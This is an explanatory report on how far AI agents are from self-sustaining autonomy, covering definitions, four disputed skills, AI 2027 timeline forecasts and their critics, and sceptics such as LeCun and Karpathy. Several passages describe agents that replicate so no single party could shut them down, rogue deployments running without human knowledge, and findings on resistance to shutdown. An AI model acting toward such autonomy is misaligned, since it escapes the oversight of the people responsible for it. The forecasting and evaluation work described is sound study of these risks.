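# How many skills AI agents still lack for self-sustaining autonomy

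## What an AI agent would need to sustain itself

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, acting, receiving the result and acting again. Self-sustaining autonomy means that such agents can keep running, pay for their computing and replace lost copies without human help, though they still rely on the human economy for chips, electricity and paying customers. Agents can already finish some programming jobs that would take a person a day or more. Yet *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found only limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions. People who study agents disagree about whether the obstacle is a few engineering problems or a basic ability that today's models lack and that more of the same training will not supply.

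A person or company currently provides an agent's accounts and pays for its computing, and the agent's work ends when that support stops. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that earned enough to cover its own costs could keep running after its operator lost interest or disappeared.

### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang describe agents as models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the job ends or the loop reaches a step limit. Schluntz and Zhang distinguish agents, which choose their own steps, from workflows, whose steps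 a programmer sets in advance. A workflow could not sustain itself, because nobody could plan in advance for everything it would have to deal with. Schluntz and Zhang also warn that letting the model choose the steps costs more and lets errors compound.

A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory files and instructions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, scaffolds help agents plan, remember important details and pursue goals with much less human oversight. They matter to the dispute because engineers can improve them without training a new model. The report attributes several recent advances in AI-assisted science more to good integration of this kind than to the raw power of the newest models.

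A scaffold also has to handle the model's limited context, the amount of text the model can take in at one time. When a long job overflows the context, the scaffold can replace the older text with a summary. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often reverse an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

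Notes and summaries matter so much because the model itself does not change while it works. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets in training and then usually leaves alone. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gives three reasons for this: changing the weights takes training infrastructure, each update needs a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks, and training on new material can badly damage old skills, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for a company that sells memory systems for agents, so the argument suits them, but *Memento-Skills* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that continual updates cost too much and are too complex.

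The researchers who built the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a set of tests of how far agents improve with experience, write the general case as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where θ stands for the weights, s for everything that the scaffold stores outside them, e for the latest experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into changes. With fixed weights the left-hand side becomes (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). Whatever an agent learns on the job must then fit into s, as notes, saved procedures and the like, which the model has to find and reread when they next become relevant. Much of the quarrel over learning concerns how much of a skill can fit there at all.

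### Two meanings of autonomy

Qu and colleagues define a "self-sovereign agent" as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without ongoing human participation. Such an agent must act without real-time oversight, obtain and spend enough resources to run without a fixed human sponsor, be able to move or re-create itself elsewhere so that no single party could easily shut it down, and modify its own behaviour as conditions change. It would still operate entirely within the human economy, relying on people to make the chips, run the power stations and buy whatever it sold.

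Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests how capable and dangerous AI models are, describes a far more demanding form of autonomy in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the physical infrastructure they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. The population could grow for a while by making its software more efficient, which would fit more copies onto the same machines. Once those gains ran out, further growth would require mining quartz, making silicon wafers, etching chips and building new power plants.

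Cotra's definition depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI systems could run the power grid but people still did the maintenance, the AI population might not survive the loss of those people, and Cotra would count that against reaching the milestone. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach it within ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she guessed that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people.

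From here on, this report is mainly about self-sustaining autonomy, the weaker milestone. People who seem to disagree about it are sometimes talking about different things. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10 per cent, but most of his reasons concern bodies and machinery. Robot hands are clumsy, a motor in an elbow wears out after a week, and a mine in Chile needs someone on site for the one per cent of the work that machines cannot do. These problems don't apply to an agent that rents its computing from a company staffed by people. Lee himself allows that an AI system might direct a whole society, with people wearing cameras and earpieces doing the manual work, a decade or more before robots could replace those people.

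The same thing happens with milestones in software. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* concerns a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, only much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, Patel made even-odds bets that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as readily as a person does by 2032. An *AI 2027* writer replied beneath Patel's essay, treated the superhuman coder and the tax milestone as roughly equivalent, and concluded that their dates hardly differed. They still disagreed about learning on the job, which the *AI 2027* writer expected by the end of 2028. METR is concerned with a rogue deployment, in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge or permission, whether or not it could earn enough to cover its costs.

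### The cycle an agent would have to keep up

Self-sustaining autonomy is like making a living because the work never ends. Broadly, the agents must repeatedly earn or otherwise obtain resources, use them to keep their computing running, repair faults, replace copies that stop working, and adapt when their environment changes.

The cycle can break at any point. An agent might complete a paid job and still lose money, since every model call and failed attempt costs something. Qu and colleagues note that evaluators lack comprehensive tests that measure revenue and running cost together, so a good score on paid work does not show whether the agent would break even. That depends as much on the price of computing, which has been falling quickly, as on skill. A population of agents that loses copies faster than it replaces them will die out, however capable each copy is. Services change their rules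 and some kinds of work disappear, so an agent that never changed its methods would eventually fail, but Qu and colleagues report that attempts at self-improvement can make an agent worse at things it used to do well.

Most tests of agents bear little resemblance to the work an agent would have to do to sustain itself. The best-known measure, METR's time horizon, is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes at a given success rate. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that it relies on tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Work outside a test tends to connect with other work and involve other people, and its goals may shift halfway through. Even if an agent passed a separate test for each stage, an evaluator might not know whether it could carry out all the stages together for a month. *The 2026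 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly treats findings on autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown as evidence about component capabilities, not as proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

### Four disputed skills

Arguments about what agents lack keep returning to four skills. A caterer who works alone needs all of them.

Long-horizon coherence means keeping to a goal and a consistent plan over many steps or days. For example, a caterer who learns in March that the bride's father cannot eat nuts must still keep almonds out of the cake in June, after two hundred phone calls and four menu changes. Agents have been weak at this, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they often lose track of their progress as tasks grow longer. The report came out in February 2026, and measured time horizons have lengthened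 since, so it is unclear how much of the weakness remains.

Error recovery means noticing one's own mistake and repairing it before it spoils the task. Suppose the caterer has ordered the chicken for the wrong Saturday. If she notices on the Monday before, she can fix it with a phone call. Otherwise, she goes on hiring staff and planning oven times around a delivery that will not come. Qu and colleagues describe a similar pattern in agent failures, where an agent takes its own earlier output as given and a small inaccuracy near the start spreads through everything built on it.

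Continual learning means improving lastingly from experience after training has ended. After thirty weddings, a caterer knows how much people eat on a hot day, and she could not write all of that knowledge down. Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone by letting a pupil make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and handing the next pupil written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, and Patel argues that users have no other way to teach language models. The *Continual Learning Exam* uses a broader definition, under which an agent that keeps useful notes and does better next time has learned, even if its weights have not changed. The same agent can therefore count as able to learn under one definition but not the other.

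The fourth skill is judgment, which here means choosing well without a quick or clear signal of success, as when an obstacle is new. Suppose the marquee firm goes bankrupt a week before the wedding. The caterer can pay double for a replacement or hire a cheap firm that nobody has heard of. She will not know for days whether she chose well, and she will never know how the other choice would have gone. For agents, even a minor obstacle can derail an entire task, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a pop-up advertisement on a website. In her debate with Lee, Cotra said that a system able to cope with a new job would consult the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and then work it out by trial and error.

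These skills overlap. An agent that cannot tell whether it has done something well will have trouble repairing the result and learning from it. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster who replied to Patel's essay, lists the ability to check one's own work, which he calls robust self-verification, as one of two things that hold back learning in current AI systems. The other is sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each experience. He adds that on many useful tasks, agents are limited by poor agentic skills or confusion rather than by an inability to learn on the job.

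### An engineering gap or a deep limitation

A missing skill is an engineering gap if existing methods will close it, whether through larger models, more training on suitable tasks, or better scaffolds. If so, scores on the skill should rise fairly steadily with each generation of models, and a better memory file should produce a visible gain. Progress on well-defined tests should also appear in ordinary work, perhaps some months later.

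A deep limitation would come from how the systems are built. The skill might improve for a while, but it should then level off well below human performance, even with more computing power and better scaffolds, until somebody finds a new method.

The two views differ on learning on the job. Patel sees no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models, and he expects their value to jump suddenly once someone does. Greenblatt calls the shortfalls "more like quantitative than qualitative issues" and thinks that AI systems are improving at both. The *AI 2027* team have built the engineering view into a forecasting method, "benchmarks-and-gaps", which starts from the expected date when AI systems will saturate a benchmark of AI research tasks and then considers the gaps that would remain.

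These predictions are harder to tell apart in data than in theory. Patel also expects companies to release a broken early version of continual learning before a good one, which from outside would look rather like steady progress. A plateau can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models did not gradually get better at adding large numbers as they were scaled up, but improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. Rising benchmark scores don't prove that a gap is closing either, because developers may have trained the model on the test questions. The report considers anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration plausible by 2030 and finds little expert agreement on which is likelier.

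People who believe agents have deep limitations don't have to expect a late date either. Qu and colleagues write that the barriers to self-supporting agents are "not resolved by scaling alone", but the same paper calls such agents a near-term possibility. Fortune (2025) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that agents lack continual learning and that working through their problems would take about a decade. According to the interview's subtitle on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called the problems "tractable". A month later Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people do, which he called "a very fundamental thing".

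Opinion falls into roughly three camps. Forecasters with short timelines, such as the *AI 2027* team and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, see few remaining gaps and no clear bottleneck to closing them. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Sceptics, including Karpathy, Patel and the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, think that agents lack basic abilities or that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. Evaluators at METR and among the contributors to the large international reviews find that agents have a growing number of the component skills but cannot yet combine them reliably.

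Cotra does not fit neatly into any of them. She works for an evaluator and forecasts short timelines, but she thinks that agents trail people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, and that even a perfect scaffold or prompt would not make up the difference.

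## The case that few gaps remain and they are closing

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. The accompanying timelines forecast is unusually explicit about what AI systems lack and how long each gap should take to close. It concerns the superhuman coder, so it doesn't directly address whether agents could sustain themselves. But two of the gaps it lists, finishing long projects and working without constant feedback, would also have to close before an agent could sustain itself.

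### Seven gaps and a sum

AI 2027's forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic with professional forecasters from FutureSearch, set a high bar. The leading AI company would have to be able to use 5 per cent of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer.

The method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks with automatic scoring. People given two hours per task scored a median of 0.12, and those given eight hours scored 0.66. In early 2025 the best AI result was about 0.6, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a scaffold that made several attempts and kept the best. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what the best person would average in eight hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record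 scores and projected saturation in 2026. They guessed that an agent at that level would still need substantial supervision on real eight-hour jobs.

They then split the remaining distance to a superhuman coder into seven gaps. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so an AI system has to cross the gaps in order and the times add up. The table gives median estimates in months, with 80 per cent ranges in brackets.

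| Gap | What the system must do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long software projects 80 per cent of the time, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Do this in files that total 500,000 lines or more | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Work without tests, from a vague description | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
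| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | Do the actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Reach the thirtyfold numbers and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Everything else | Close any gap the forecasters missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
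| Sum of medians | | about 43 | about 33 | about 75 |

The gaps are measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate, so closing them may take fewer calendar months. In the forecasters' simulation, AI systems speed up research as they cross the gaps. Lifland's median estimate is that a superhuman coder would make progress on algorithms 8.5 times faster. The simulation also draws a value for each gap from its range instead of adding up the medians. The median arrival date for a superhuman coder was 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch, and Lifland's 80 per cent range ran from 2025 to beyond 2050.

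The first row shows how the method works when there is a trend to extend. Lifland thought that an agent that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80 per cent time horizon of between half an hour and 15 hours, and that the milestone needed between 8 and 1,000 hours. Because he used lognormal distributions, the median is the geometric mean of the two ends, which is about 2.7 hours for the first range and 89 hours for the second. The number of doublings between them is

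log₂(89 / 2.7) ≈ 5

His estimate of the doubling time ranges from half a month to 18 months, with a median of 3 months, so the gap comes to about 15 months. The simulation, which lets the doubling time change along the way, gave 18 months.

There is much less evidence for the other rows. On feedback loops, Lifland wrote that once agents can do long projects with tests, "it doesn't seem that hard to generalize to more vague tasks", since long projects contain plenty of vague subtasks. He also admitted that progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly brought less practical benefit than he expected. He got his range by multiplying three rough guesses with the help of a chatbot. FutureSearch's forecasters were more worried, noting that agents on RE-Bench had consulted the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 for human experts. This suggests that agents' performance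 would drop more than humans' without a score.

Even so, no forecaster's median estimate for closing any single gap exceeded nineteen months, and the most skeptical forecasters' estimates totaled about six years before adjusting for any speed-up. If the list is right, closing the gaps on it does not require a new theory of intelligence.

### What the critics attacked

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examines the simulation's assumptions and structure. Much of the critique concerns the assumption that time horizons may grow faster than exponentially, according to the sympathetic post *The practical value of flawed models*.

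Lifland had given that a 45 per cent chance. In those runs, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

With AI 2027's starting doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. This result doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so a system that could manage only one-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon at the same time as one that could manage fifteen-minute tasks. The evidence for assuming that each doubling takes less time than the last was thin. Doubling had sped up in 2024 and 2025, though there were few data points, and for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than the step from one day to two.

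Lifland replied that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the chance of such growth. He had already revised the model in May to make such growth more likely as horizons lengthened and to give more weight to diminishing returns in software research. His median from the gaps method moved from December 2028 to March 2030. titotal thought the new version answered some of the objections but not most of them. The AI 2027 team also conceded that a graph they had circulated did not show a typical run, and that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model. They still considered theirs the least bad timelines model available. titotal wanted a model to have a strong conceptual basis or a good fit to past data before anyone acted on its results, while *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argued that titotal's demand for fit was excessive in several places.

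The faster-than-exponential curve matters less for the list of gaps than it seems to. Lifland says it has much more effect on the forecast's other method, which extends METR's time-horizon trend, and he puts more weight on the gaps. A more serious objection, in *Comments on AI 2027*, is that people have poor intuitions about which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI systems have passed the old ones. A reply on the same page conceded part of this, recalling that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess. The last row of the table was supposed to cover surprises and should be the largest if the objection is right, but Lifland gave it 5.5 months and Jurkovic 3. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, whose forecasters roughly accepted the date for RE-Bench, likewise argued that an AI that saturates the benchmark might be very far from a superhuman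 coder in production.

### How the dates moved

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead forecaster of the AI 2027 scenario, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 before publication, according to a co-author in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year. In its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, pushed its forecast for full automation of coding back by about three to five years, mainly because it now expected less speed-up from AI before that point.

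That model has a new milestone, the automated coder, at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). New time-horizon data was part of the reason, but Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the AI Futures Project's account of why their forecasts differ, Lifland says that Kokotajlo requires a lower success rate and counts the necessary tasks as shorter. Kokotajlo also argues that the coder need only reach a point where its time horizon grows faster than the tasks it faces, an argument Lifland says he doesn't fully understand.

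By August they were relying less on time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If U₀ is today's uplift, U* the uplift at which the automated coder arrives and d the doubling time, the wait is

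t = d × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, and the evidence for that conflicts. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an internal survey in April, while METR found between 1.04 and 1.2 and warned that its method biased the figure downwards. An uplift of 1.2 in the same formula moves the date to about May 2029. An uplift of 4, with the 3.5-month doubling time that the forecasters derived from the Anthropic surveys, moves it to about May 2027. After weighing several methods, the forecasters settled on medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

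The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which they called "very unexpected". Even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

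Lifland and colleagues reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the levels of automation that Anthropic reports gave late 2027, and employees' estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. The runs of their older model that matched the 1.7 figure had a median of February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since much of the input concerns a single company. They acknowledged that they had published in a hurry, that employees may overestimate their gains, and that they could not say with confidence why their earlier model had been wrong.

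The claim that nothing stands in the way of further acceleration is central to this position, but outsiders cannot check it because, as Zvi notes, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Zvi found the update directionally correct, but in a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. The computer scientist Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research.

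The group has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The group revised the figure to 75 per cent in July and to 70 to 90 per cent in August. A critic on the site Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted level by the group's own estimate, and that benchmark scores and data centres made up most of the 65 per cent. A reply there noted that the AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. By November the group thought AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Either AI's contribution to research changed very quickly during 2026 or the earlier estimates of it were poor, and the possibility that they were poor should lower confidence in the newest estimate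 too.

### Cotra's longer road to a harder milestone

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and more likely than not within ten, though she did not claim that today's agents are nearly there. She wrote that agents beat human experts on one-shot tasks but do poorly on long, open-ended projects because their learning and memory are weak. For example, they could not yet run a vending machine at a profit, which takes much the same skill an agent would need to live off its earnings.

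She expects these weaknesses to shrink while companies automate software work and physical production. She thinks that once AI can handle a stage of its own production, AI companies, chip plants and equipment makers will race to automate it because that will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay wide adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

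When Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated the forecast, Lee raised the problem of tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings stop which fault on which machine. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems on that knowledge, because automating those workers would be profitable. They would have used reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Alternatively, she said, AI systems might learn from few enough examples to work it out for themselves.

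The interviewer, Clara Collier, asked about the many suppliers further up the chain, where the incentive to automate is weaker. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would cover them. Her first answer therefore applies to valuable, well-known jobs, and everything else depends on broad competence or quick learning, which is where she says agents lag. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly grant in the scenario's notes that general-purpose AI systems seem to need more data and computing than people do to learn real-world skills.

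In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains how she expects this deficit to close. She thinks that if AI agents replaced every human researcher today, they would probably get "catastrophically stuck" and progress would stop within weeks. She expects agents to become barely able to carry on AI research alone within the next couple of years, and to matter more to it than people do perhaps two years after that. Research would then speed up enormously, and the resulting systems could probably learn new skills, including physical ones, from orders of magnitude less data. Her forecast therefore doesn't require anyone to solve learning on the job directly, but it does assume that AI research can go a long way without it.

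Anyone who accepts Cotra's forecast should presumably expect self-sustaining autonomy, the weaker milestone, sooner.

### Why past gaps count as evidence

All of these forecasts rest on a view of recent history. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that AI seems to have advanced faster over the past ten years than most people expected, and that most experts misjudged it too. In her debate with Lee, Cotra says that engineers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time with specialised programs, but that coding, conversation, essay writing and history questions all arrived at about the same time, when companies trained models on a very broad range of material. She expects the range to keep widening, through reinforcement learning and into physical work. Scaffolds also helped, and better prompts helped models add large numbers. Anyone who had called one of these limitations permanent would have been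 wrong within a few years.

This is a good argument against confident claims that a particular skill is out of reach. It is a weaker argument that few skills remain, because computers mastered chess decades ago while still lacking nearly all other skills. Lifland and Jurkovic's method requires the remaining skills to be both attainable and few.

People in this camp have said some of what would change their minds. Cotra would push her dates back if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years, or if machines did not take over more of the work of producing AI. Lifland and his colleagues say that METR's report changed their views in November more than any other evidence, so a revision of its estimate from twice the historical rate towards 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, should undo much of that change. Slow growth in the length of real jobs that agents finish would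 also count against the camp's view. Naam reports that this length, measured at 80 per cent reliability, grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October 2026 than the original scenario projected.

The forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so they can be tested against their dates only if companies keep going at full speed. On that condition, Zvi says he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

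## The case that basic abilities are missing

Sceptics about independent agents generally accept that AI systems are improving, but argue that they still lack something an independent agent would need. They disagree about what is missing. Some argue that language models are the wrong kind of system, and others that each gain in reliability takes as much work as the last, that models become impressive faster than they become useful, or that machines take decades to spread even once they work. These arguments lead to different predictions, though people often treat them as one, and some have held up much better in 2026 than others.

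### Predicting before acting

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the most sweeping objection. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that an industry backed by hundreds of billions of dollars was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts how an action will change the world, so that the system can plan by comparing the likely results of several actions before choosing one. At Davos in January, according to Fortune (2026), LeCun said he could not imagine how anyone would build agents without this ability.

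A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, and Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* points to a version that learns from video. This version turns what it sees into a more abstract description and predicts how that description will change, instead of predicting every pixel of the next frame. To predict that a pushed cup will fall off a table, it would not need to predict the reflections on the cup.

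The argument is strongest for mistakes that an agent cannot undo, such as deleting its only backup. In much of what agents do on computers, mistakes are easier to correct. A programming agent can run its code in a safe copy, read the error message and try again, so trial and error partly replaces prediction.

That may be why LeCun's view of agents has held up poorly in software. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that programming agents suddenly became useful in December 2025 without any progress, as far as he could tell, on world models or continual learning. He credits more data, more computing power and reinforcement learning. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a widely believed conjecture in geometry. The model listed possible approaches and worked through them until it found one that succeeded,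 which makes it hard to argue that it cannot plan at all.

LeCun's claims about the physical world look stronger. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he calls language models "completely useless" for signals such as video and industrial sensor data. He points out that we still have no household robots or cars that can drive themselves anywhere (level five).

LeCun accepts that today's models are useful and have a market. But in *AI for the Real World*, an interview by Gamble, he answered "Absolutely no" when asked whether they will lead to human-level intelligence. He gave no date, so his examples are the best guide to what would refute his answer. A system built on a language model that could keep house or drive anywhere, without a separately trained world model, would presumably do so. Language models and world models may also converge before the question is settled, because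 the transformer, the network design behind language models, can learn from audio and video too. LeCun has a financial interest in the answer, since he co-founded AMI Labs, which builds world models and has raised over $1 billion. But he was already making the argument in May 2025, before he left Meta.

Even if LeCun is right, agents might become self-sustaining. His claim is about human-level intelligence, and an agent might support itself by programming even if it understands physical objects less well than a ten-year-old does.

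### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents would take a decade, using a demanding definition. He meant something like an employee or an intern, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted. In Patel's interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy admits that the figure is partly intuition, based on about fifteen years of seeing how predictions in the field turned out.

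The rest of his argument comes from his five years leading Tesla's work on self-driving. Around 2014 a Waymo car gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close. He describes what followed as a "march of nines". Getting something to work 90 per cent of the time is the first nine, 99 per cent is the second, 99.9 per cent is the third, and each takes the same amount of work. Tesla got through two or three in his five years there. He thinks the same applies to serious software, where one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

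This sounds like a recipe for slow progress, but it actually implies exponential growth. Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability ε and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing N steps is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which falls to one half at roughly

N ≈ 0.69 / ε

An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right has even odds of finishing a job of about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, the same odds hold for a job of about 690 steps. If each additional nine of reliability takes the same effort, steady work will make feasible jobs ten times longer at regular intervals.

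METR's time horizons have grown in much the same way. Wiblin puts their recent doubling time at four months, or a tenfold increase about every 13 months. Tesla needed 20 to 30 months for each additional nine of reliability. The comparison is rough, because agents repair some of their mistakes and their errors are not independent. But it suggests that Karpathy and the *AI 2027* forecasters disagree mainly about how fast agents will gain nines and how many they need.

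Patel objected that carmakers had spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. Karpathy doubted that the models have as much of these abilities as Patel suggested. Patel also objected that another copy of a model costs far less than another car, and Karpathy agreed, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. This is relevant to self-sustaining agents because they could do nearly all their work on computers.

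Karpathy also warned that driverless cars look more independent than they are, because staff in remote centres help them. An agent that seems to run itself might likewise depend on somebody who approves its payments or restarts it when it gets stuck.

His second reason for long timelines was that agents had been little help with nanochat, his program of about 8,000 lines for building a small chatbot from start to finish. They kept mistaking it for conventional code. For example, he had written his own routine to synchronize several chips during training, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He concluded that agents are bad at code that nobody has written before, which is the kind AI researchers need.

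Karpathy changed his mind about much of this within months. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reported that he wrote about 80 per cent of his code by hand in November and left about 80 per cent to agents in December. In February, Willison (2026) quoted him saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reported that one agent took 30 minutes to build him a video-analysis dashboard that would have taken a weekend three months earlier. He still advised people to watch agents closely, because they make wrong assumptions, build on them without checking, and don't ask when they are confused.

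By the autumn Karpathy was saying that a few people with the best systems could finish in weeks what used to take experts years. In Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he adds that most professionals still see only "a modest uplift". None of these statements includes a new date for an agent that could replace an employee. He has taken back the claim that agents don't work, at least for programming, but it is unclear whether he still expects the rest to take until about 2035. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as saying that he is becoming the bottleneck, because he still has to know what is worth building and how to direct his agents.

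Karpathy's own test for agents was whether an employer would prefer one to a human employee or intern. The march of nines can be tested separately. If each additional nine of reliability began to take less work than the one before, as *AI 2027*'s faster-than-exponential curves effectively assume, his experience at Tesla would be a poor guide to agents.

### Impressive faster than useful

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that models are becoming impressive at the rate that people with short timelines expect, but useful only at the slower rate that people with long timelines expect. His evidence was that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. If models were about to learn on the job as people do, most of this training would be pointless. If they are not, Patel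 thinks they cannot take over most jobs, because most jobs depend on skills and context that workers pick up in their particular workplace.

Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said AI would struggle with part of her work, judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because each lab prepares its slides differently and it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for every small task in every lab.

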